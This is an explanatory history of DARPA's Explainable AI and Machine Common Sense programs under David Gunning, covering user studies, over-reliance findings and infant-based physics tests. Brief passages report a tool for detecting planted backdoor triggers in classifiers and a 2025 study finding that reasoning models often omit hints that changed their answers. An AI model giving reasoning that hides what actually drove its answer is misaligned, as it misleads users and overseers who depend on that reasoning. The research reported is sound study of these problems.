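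A larger study from Oregon State University came out in March 2019, while Gunning was still program manager. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, recruited 124 people with no training in AI to watch a program play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points the program had to attack one of four targets. It had learned by trial and error to estimate how many points each attack would eventually bring, and the researchers split this estimate into six types of points:

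*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q*_c(*s*, *a*)

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the program estimates it will get from action *a* in situation *s*, and each *Q*_c is the part that comes from one type of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. With invented numbers, attacking a fort might be worth +120 for destroying it and −30 for later harm to friendly forts. The total is 90, which is more than the 70 for attacking a tank, so the program attacks the fort. The interface showed the parts as bars so that a user could see this trade-off. It could also show heat maps of the objects that had most influenced each bar.

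One group saw the bars, a second saw the heat maps, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the program made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. People who saw both displays scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (*p* = 0.005), but people who saw only one did not.

The bars also revealed a flaw in the program, which predicted that it would lose points for hitting its own side even when it was attacking enemies, although it almost never hit its own side. Eight people noticed this, all of whom had seen the bars. So an explanation can reveal a problem that isn't apparent from a system's behavior, but most of the people who saw the bars didn't mention it.

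No group got better at predicting the program's next move over the session. When the program made a choice that people found counterintuitive, every group did worse than random guessing. On three of the decisions, the people with both displays did worst and the people with no explanation did best. The group with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. People could describe the program better in general and still fail to predict what it would do next, which is what an operator most needs from a mental model.

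Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, tested prediction more directly. Their paper, from the Rutgers team, came out after the handover, though the team had begun work on the method under Gunning. Bayesian Teaching treats an explanation as a lesson. It picks the training photos that would lead a simulated learner to the same answer as the network. For a choice between two categories, the learner's probability of agreeing with the network is:

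agreement = (fit to the network's category) ÷ (fit to the network's category + fit to the other category)

"Fit" measures how well the new photo matches the example photos from each category. In one case from the study, the network mislabeled a photo of a barn as a flagpole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the photo's fit is 0.09 to a pair of flagpole examples and 0.01 to a pair of barn examples. Agreement is then 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.01), or 0.9. The researchers counted examples as helpful if their agreement score was above 0.8, so these four photos would qualify. Users also saw heat maps, which here showed the network focusing on the barn's weathervane.

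Each participant looked at 150 photos and guessed which of two categories the network had chosen for each. People who saw no explanations tended to assume that the network would choose the same category they would.

| Share predicted correctly | No explanation (76 people) | Full explanation (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Network's correct answers | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Network's mistakes | 32.5% | 44.0% |
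| All photos | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Explanations helped people anticipate the network's mistakes but also made them slightly too suspicious of its correct answers. The overall gain depended on an unusual mix of photos, because the researchers had chosen 100 that the network got wrong and only 50 that it got right. If people were just as accurate on each kind of photo with a system that was right 80 percent of the time, explanations would lower their overall score from about 75 percent to about 72 percent. The break-even point is a system that is right about 64 percent of the time. This is a rough calculation, since people might well behave differently with a better system, but it shows that an explanation can lower users' overall score even when it helps them spot errors.

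Some of the program's explanation methods were useful to developers, whom Gunning had been glad to leave to others. Turek describes a Berkeley technique called "guided zoom", which checks whether a classifier's evidence for a label resembles the evidence it found in training. The technique raised accuracy on a set of bird photos from 82.3 to 85.0 percent. Carnegie Mellon built a tool for finding hidden triggers that attackers plant in a classifier to make it fail. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors alone.

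### Unfinished plans and the public toolkit

The psychology team was also supposed to turn its theory into a computational model of explanation. In their 2021 retrospective in *Applied AI Letters*, Gunning, Vorm, Wang and Turek called this "a bridge too far". A working model could have estimated how an explanation would change a user's understanding before anyone ran a study. The simulated learner at Rutgers did something similar, but only for choosing between two image categories.

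Dropping the common test problems also made it impossible to tell from the results which team's method explains best. Berkeley measured trust ratings, Oregon State scored written descriptions, and Rutgers counted correct predictions, each on a different task.

The evaluators did develop a common way to judge the studies themselves, the Explanation Scoring System. As the retrospective describes it, experts assess whether a study's design is suitable, including its task, users, explanations and data analysis. It uses the content validity ratio, a standard measure of agreement that Hoffman and colleagues had also used for their satisfaction questionnaire. The ratio is 0 when exactly half the experts approve of an item and 1 when all of them do:

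ratio = (number who approve − half the experts) ÷ (half the experts)

If 28 of 35 experts approve, the ratio is (28 − 17.5) ÷ 17.5, or 0.6. A high score means that a study is well designed, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanations in the study are good.

According to DARPA's web page for the program, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the last planned product was a library of software for building explainable systems. This became the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK). The software company Kitware built one part of it, xaitk-saliency, a free package that makes heat maps for image models. Hu, Tunison and colleagues presented the package at an AI conference in 2023 in *Xaitk-Saliency*, so work on it continued after the program ended. Kitware's *Release Process and Notes* lists 13 versions up to 0.9.0, and the software index entry *xaitk_saliency* has a later one, 0.9.1. Neither gives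 release dates, so they don't show whether anyone still maintains the package in 2026.

### Later evidence on explanations and reliance

The program assumed that good explanations would lead to appropriate trust. Later experiments have often found that explanations make people trust a system more without making them better at noticing its mistakes.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. When the model explained its answers, people relied on them more, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A contradiction gives people a reason to doubt that particular answer, which a fluent explanation of a wrong answer does not.

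Letting users ask questions does not solve this. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) compares a conversational assistant that explains an AI system with an ordinary dashboard of explanations. People who used the assistant understood the system better and trusted it more, but both groups over-relied on it, and a version of the assistant powered by a language model increased over-reliance. The paper suggests that explanations gave people an "illusion of explanatory depth", the feeling of understanding something better than they do. This is a serious problem for the psychology team's chain, because people understood the system better but still did not trust it appropriately.

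A simpler problem is that people may not read the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an online study in which many participants spent little time on the explanations and did not always consider them in detail. At Rutgers, by contrast, the instructions told people that the "robot" sometimes made mistakes and that they should look at the examples closely.

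The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 paper by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two performed better alone. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference. An average over so many tasks can hide cases where explanations help, and according to Turek's list of lessons, they help mainly on hard tasks and when the system is wrong. But the program's premise is too strong as a general rule. An explanation is likely to produce appropriate trust only if the user studies it and it looks different when the system is wrong.

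Language models can also write a convincing explanation that leaves out what determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions and examined cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Newer models have replaced both, but a model's explanation is still generated text that may not match the computation behind the answer.

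Gunning, Vorm, Wang and Turek wrote their retrospective before the public had much experience with such models. They wrote that the "AI apocalypse" had become "a distant curiosity". Some leading researchers now disagree. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, considers the risk of an AI takeover substantial. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has warned that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent system under control.

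## Machine Common Sense and the limits of deep learning

Gunning's last new program at DARPA was Machine Common Sense, which the agency announced in October 2018. It dealt with the everyday knowledge that Project Halo's knowledge bases had lacked.

Gunning's *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018) gave two examples of common sense. Anyone asked whether an elephant can fit through a doorway says no without measuring either one. Anyone who reads "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York" knows that the canyon wasn't flying. People don't write this kind of knowledge down because it's obvious, so a program can't easily collect it from text.

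Gunning called the absence of common sense "perhaps the most significant barrier" between the narrow AI of the day and more general, human-like AI. A system without common sense can't judge a situation that its developers did not foresee, so they have to train or program it for every new one. He wanted a common sense "service" that other AI systems could consult, for example to check whether a planned action was reasonable.

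### Why earlier attempts fell short

The best-known attempt was Cyc, which Gunning knew from his time at Cycorp. By 2018 its builders had spent 35 years writing common sense down as logic. Gunning thought the result was impressive but not generally useful, mainly because human concepts can apply partially and logical symbols can't. A person would call a tent flap a sort of door, for instance, but the symbol for "door" either applies to it or doesn't. Questions in ordinary English also never quite matched Cyc's symbols, and developers had to adjust its general concepts for each application.

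Other researchers built programs to gather the knowledge from the Web. Never Ending Language Learning (NELL), a Carnegie Mellon project led by Tom Mitchell, started with a few hundred categories and relations and 10 to 15 examples of each. It had been reading the Web continuously since January 2010 and had collected 120 million beliefs, such as that the Maple Leafs won the Stanley Cup, each with a confidence score. This took far less work than writing rules by hand. But the beliefs were often ambiguous or inconsistent, and Gunning judged that systems like NELL could do little more than look up answers.

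Gunning thought that both approaches lacked concepts grounded in perception, and that this might be their most critical limitation. He relied on grounded cognition, a psychological theory that people build concepts from memories of seeing and doing. According to this theory, thinking of a door partly reactivates the experience of opening one, and people answer the elephant question by running a quick mental simulation. He acknowledged that AI researchers disagreed about how much grounding mattered.

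In the paper, Gunning criticized systems that needed careful training for every task, but he also counted recent deep learning research among his main reasons to try again. One reason was embeddings, which represent a concept as a list of numbers so that similar concepts get similar lists. In an invented example with two numbers per concept, "door" might be (0.9, 0.2), "gate" (0.8, 0.3) and "soup" (0.1, 0.9). The distance from "door" to "gate" is about 0.14, and from "door" to "soup" about 1.06. Embeddings can therefore represent degrees of similarity, which Cyc's symbols could not.

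Another reason was that networks had begun to learn by predicting what comes next in a video. This needs no human labels, because the video itself provides the answer. Predicting every pixel had proved too hard, but in 2016 researchers showed that a network could predict the embedding of a future frame instead. Facebook researchers had also trained a network to predict whether towers of blocks would fall.

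### A child and a librarian

DARPA's 2018 broad agency announcement, *Machine Common Sense (MCS)*, set out two strategies. The first was to build a system that learns from experience, like a child. The second was to build one that learns from the Web, like a research librarian, and answers questions about everyday life in words and pictures.

Gunning clearly favored the approach based on what young children know. In an interview with the news outlet GCN, carried in Defense One's *DARPA wants AI with common sense*, he said he believed the "magic answer is somehow buried in what human children know" at the age of one.

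The child strategy drew on decades of experiments with infants. Psychologists had studied six areas of early knowledge, and the program chose three: objects, agents (people or other things that act toward goals) and places. Gunning listed three principles that infants seem to expect objects to follow: they hold together, move along continuous paths, and move only when something touches them. Psychologists disagreed about whether such knowledge comes in separate systems or whether the systems interact from birth, but the program needed only a list of milestones from 0 to 18 months, ranging from expecting that hidden objects still exist to helping someone who needs it. The models did not have to reach the milestones in the same order as children, but DARPA wanted them to match an 18-month-old by the end.

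DARPA planned to test each milestone at three levels. Here is what they might involve for a ball that rolls behind a screen:

- Prediction: the model watches a video and signals surprise if the screen lifts and the ball has vanished.
- Learning from experience: the model sees an unfamiliar ball, learns that it bounces unusually high, and expects it to do so again.
- Problem solving: the model controls a simulated body and has to go behind the screen to get the ball.

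The librarian strategy had a simpler test, which consisted of five sets of questions from the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit in Seattle. The sets covered everyday events in text, everyday events in images, the most likely explanation of an observation, physical objects, and social behavior. Only the first set was finished in 2018. In one of its questions, a woman sits down at a piano on stage, and the right continuation is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys." One wrong choice is that she smiles with someone as the music plays.

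The table shows the targets. For the child strategy, each percentage is the share of milestones at which a model should match human performance.

| Year | Prediction | Learning from experience | Problem solving | Allen Institute questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | none | none | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 30% | none | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% for objects, 50% for agents and places | 50% | 80% |

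DARPA said it would not use these targets to drop teams, although Gunning's earlier assistant program, PAL, had a yearly go/no-go test. The targets in the last column were also more ambitious than Gunning's own forecast. Defense One reported that the best models were answering about 55 percent of the finished set correctly, and Gunning told GCN that he hoped for 70 to 75 percent by the end of the program.

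DARPA divided the work into three technical areas: the childlike models, their test environment, and the question-answering systems. Teams building the childlike models had to include developmental psychologists as well as AI researchers. The developers included UC Berkeley and Oregon State University on the child strategy, and the University of Washington and two teams from the University of Southern California on the librarian strategy. A separate group of psychologists and engineers tested the childlike models.

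The program was due to start in June 2019 and run for four years. Gunning left DARPA that year. Matt Turek, who also took over Explainable AI, succeeded him on Machine Common Sense, and Howard Shrobe was running the program by June 2022. Gunning chose the problem and the tests, but the results below were published under his successors.

### How to measure surprise

Infants can't describe what they expect, so psychologists use violation-of-expectation tests, which measure how long infants look at an event. A baby who sees a ball vanish behind a screen tends to look longer than one who sees it stay put, and researchers take the extra looking as a sign of surprise.

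A model has no gaze to time, so the program required it to output a surprise signal. DARPA did not prescribe a formula, but a standard choice is:

surprise = log₂(1 ÷ *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave, in advance, to what then happened. The unit is bits. Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and the screen lifts. With invented numbers, model A expects the ball to be there with a probability of 0.98, and model B has no idea:

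| Model | Surprise if the ball is there | Surprise if the ball has vanished |
|---|---|---|
| A | log₂(1 ÷ 0.98) = 0.03 bits | log₂(1 ÷ 0.02) = 5.64 bits |
| B | log₂(1 ÷ 0.5) = 1 bit | log₂(1 ÷ 0.5) = 1 bit |

Model A passes because its surprise score is much higher for the impossible ending than for the possible one. Model B scores the same on both, so the test gives no evidence that it has learned object permanence, the fact that things continue to exist when out of sight. For a network that predicts the next frame instead of giving probabilities, researchers can measure surprise as the distance between the predicted frame and the real one.

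A surprise signal can also be high for the wrong reason. If model A has never seen a green cylinder, its signal may rise because the cylinder is unfamiliar, whether or not it vanishes. *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence* (Moore, Oakes and colleagues, 2022) describes how the program's evaluators addressed this with factorial design, a method from experimental psychology that tests every combination of several scene features.

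In one of the evaluators' tests, an object crosses a room with two screens. In the possible version, it goes behind the first screen, reappears in the gap, goes behind the second and comes out the other side. In the impossible version, it never appears in the gap. The evaluators also ran the test without screens, where the object in the impossible version vanishes in plain view. The objects were familiar or unfamiliar, and they slid straight across, slid at an angle or flew through the air. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, so the evaluators could see which feature had caused a failure.

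Developers could train their models on any data, but the evaluators' scene generator produced only possible scenes and left out some of the shapes and movements used in the test, since infants don't practice on the laboratory's videos.

### What the program found

Moore and colleagues reported patterns instead of scores, so their paper doesn't show whether any team met DARPA's targets. On average, the models judged possible scenes better when the object was never hidden, and did better with sliding objects than with thrown ones. Some models handled unfamiliar objects better than other models did.

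Every model was also biased toward labeling scenes impossible. For example, a model that correctly flagged 90 percent of impossible scenes but also flagged 40 percent of possible ones would score 75 percent on a test with equal numbers of each. But it would raise a false alarm at two out of every five ordinary events, making it unusable for checking whether another system's actions were reasonable, one of the uses Gunning had in mind.

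The clearest comparison with infants was *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023), a study partly funded by the program. It tested 11-month-olds and three neural network models on the same six tasks about agents. The infants, who gave 288 responses, expected agents to have goals and pursue them rationally, but the models did not capture this knowledge.

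The evaluators later moved toward problem-solving tasks. In one, a simulated agent sees a reward disappear behind one of two identical screens and must go to the correct side. Moore and colleagues had good reason to add such tasks, because children can pass a test that measures where they look and fail one that requires them to act. Infants look longer when a falling object seems to pass through a solid obstacle, but two-year-olds asked to reach for a falling object reach below the obstacle, as if it weren't there. A model might likewise signal surprise correctly but be unable to act on the same knowledge.

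DARPA's own announcements concentrated on robots. DARPA (2022) reported that a Berkeley algorithm let four-legged robots adapt to new terrain, and that a two-legged robot at Oregon State learned to walk on a treadmill while carrying sloshing liquids. A many-fingered hand from the University of Utah grasped unfamiliar objects more than 93 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for existing methods that learned passively. All of them trained in simulation. These results are useful, but balance is not among Gunning's milestones, and a robot can keep its balance without any understanding of objects hidden from view.

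The librarian teams, meanwhile, were building a knowledge base of symbolic statements written by a machine. This kept Cyc's format but avoided the decades of human labor that Cyc required.

Moore and colleagues expected the program to end in 2024, a year later than planned, with about 40 tests. Moore has since given a "post-mortem" talk on it, *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence*, covering the weaknesses the program exposed in current AI.

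### The 2018 diagnosis and later models

Gunning's forecast for the question sets was out of date almost immediately. BERT, a language model that Google researchers also published in October 2018, answered about 86 percent of the first set correctly, close to the human score of 88 percent. BERT had learned mostly by filling in missing words in text. "HellaSwag: Can a Machine Really Finish Your Sentence?" later reported that BERT relied partly on patterns in how the wrong answers were written. The paper introduced a harder version of the set, also called HellaSwag, on which BERT scored below 50 percent and people scored about 95 percent. By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had matched the human score on HellaSwag.

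GPT-4's training text may have included HellaSwag questions, which had been public since 2019. Even so, these results count against Gunning's claim about grounding, at least for questions in words. A model with no physical experience of doors could answer questions about them, apparently because enough text contains indirect evidence of what people leave unsaid.

Tests made of new questions are more informative. Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues built one called INTUIT, which generates new short stories and asks about the physical and social events in them. The 147 people they tested generally did better than four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, especially on questions about what objects are for and what characters intend. Much stronger models have since replaced all four, so the study is better evidence of a weakness in 2025 models than in current ones.

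Video is closer to what Gunning had in mind, but researchers disagree about how much must be built into a model. In 2022, DeepMind researchers published a model that drew on findings from infant research and represented a scene as separate objects. It did far better at intuitive physics than versions without that design. Susan Hespos, an infancy researcher who wrote a commentary on the work, told Scientific American that learning from experience goes far but has limits.

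Researchers at Meta challenged that conclusion in early 2025. Their model V-JEPA learned from ordinary videos by predicting the embeddings of missing parts, much like the method Gunning had singled out in 2018. It had no built-in knowledge of objects, yet it told possible from impossible videos about 98 percent of the time on IntPhys, a violation-of-expectation test. A few months later Meta released IntPhys 2, which has more complex scenes. Most models tested at its release scored near 50 percent, the same as guessing, while people scored almost perfectly. The results suggest that prediction alone can teach a model simple object permanence, but that models of that period couldn't yet apply it in cluttered, unfamiliar scenes.

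Moore remains unconvinced that language models have closed the gap. *Can AI Take Common Sense from a Baby?*, an April 2025 Human Centered podcast with him, describes them as lacking a baby's ability to handle new situations without words or extra training. This definition of common sense is narrower than Gunning's, which included the facts an average adult knows.

The "barrier" claim has therefore proved only partly right. Gunning expected that general AI would need a foundation of common sense like a one-year-old's, but language models became useful for a huge range of tasks before anyone had shown that they had one. His diagnosis fits robots better. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), a set of tests for robot control systems, includes one based on the psychologist Jean Piaget's work with infants. The robot must retrieve an object after watching it disappear into one of several possible hiding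 places, an ability that researchers still consider worth testing in late 2026.

### Is integration the key to general intelligence?

In 2020, after leaving DARPA, Gunning published *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Systems* with Brachman and Burke in the collection *DARPA's Impact on AI*. They took a broader view of what AI lacked, arguing that the key to general intelligence is to integrate perception, memory, reasoning, learning and action. Their example is a person assembling a wooden desk. To notice that a drawer is upside down, the person needs both eyesight and knowledge of what drawers are for. The person must also connect the instructions with past experience, act, check the result and perhaps ask for help.

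In their view, the parts of a system must shape each other's work, so plugging together the best vision program and the best planning program would not be enough. What a robot knows should affect what it sees, and learning should happen throughout the system. They also argued that research fields drift apart unless a funder brings them together, and that DARPA is uniquely placed to do so. All three had worked on DARPA programs, so they were partly defending their own careers.

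The best current evidence for their view comes from robots. In the hiding test, a robot has to see where the object went, remember the location, infer that the object is still there and open the right drawer, so good vision alone is not enough. Language models have also become more useful as developers have connected them to search engines, programming tools and stores of past work.

The best argument against it is that nobody had to design most of the integration in modern AI. Developers trained single large networks on text, and later on images and sound. Those networks learned to translate, answer questions and write programs without a separate module for each. Even within Machine Common Sense, Berkeley's walking robots learned in simulation without anyone specifying where their feet should go. If training can connect abilities by itself, a funder may make more progress by paying for more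 data and computing power than by asking for a better architecture.

The article leaves some room for this by allowing that an intelligent system might not have separate parts at all. But that makes part of its thesis hard to dispute, because almost any system that people would call generally intelligent must use its abilities together. The claim that matters for research funding is that people must design the connections. Progress in language models since 2020 is strong evidence against that claim, but the question is still open for robots working in unfamiliar homes or on battlefields.
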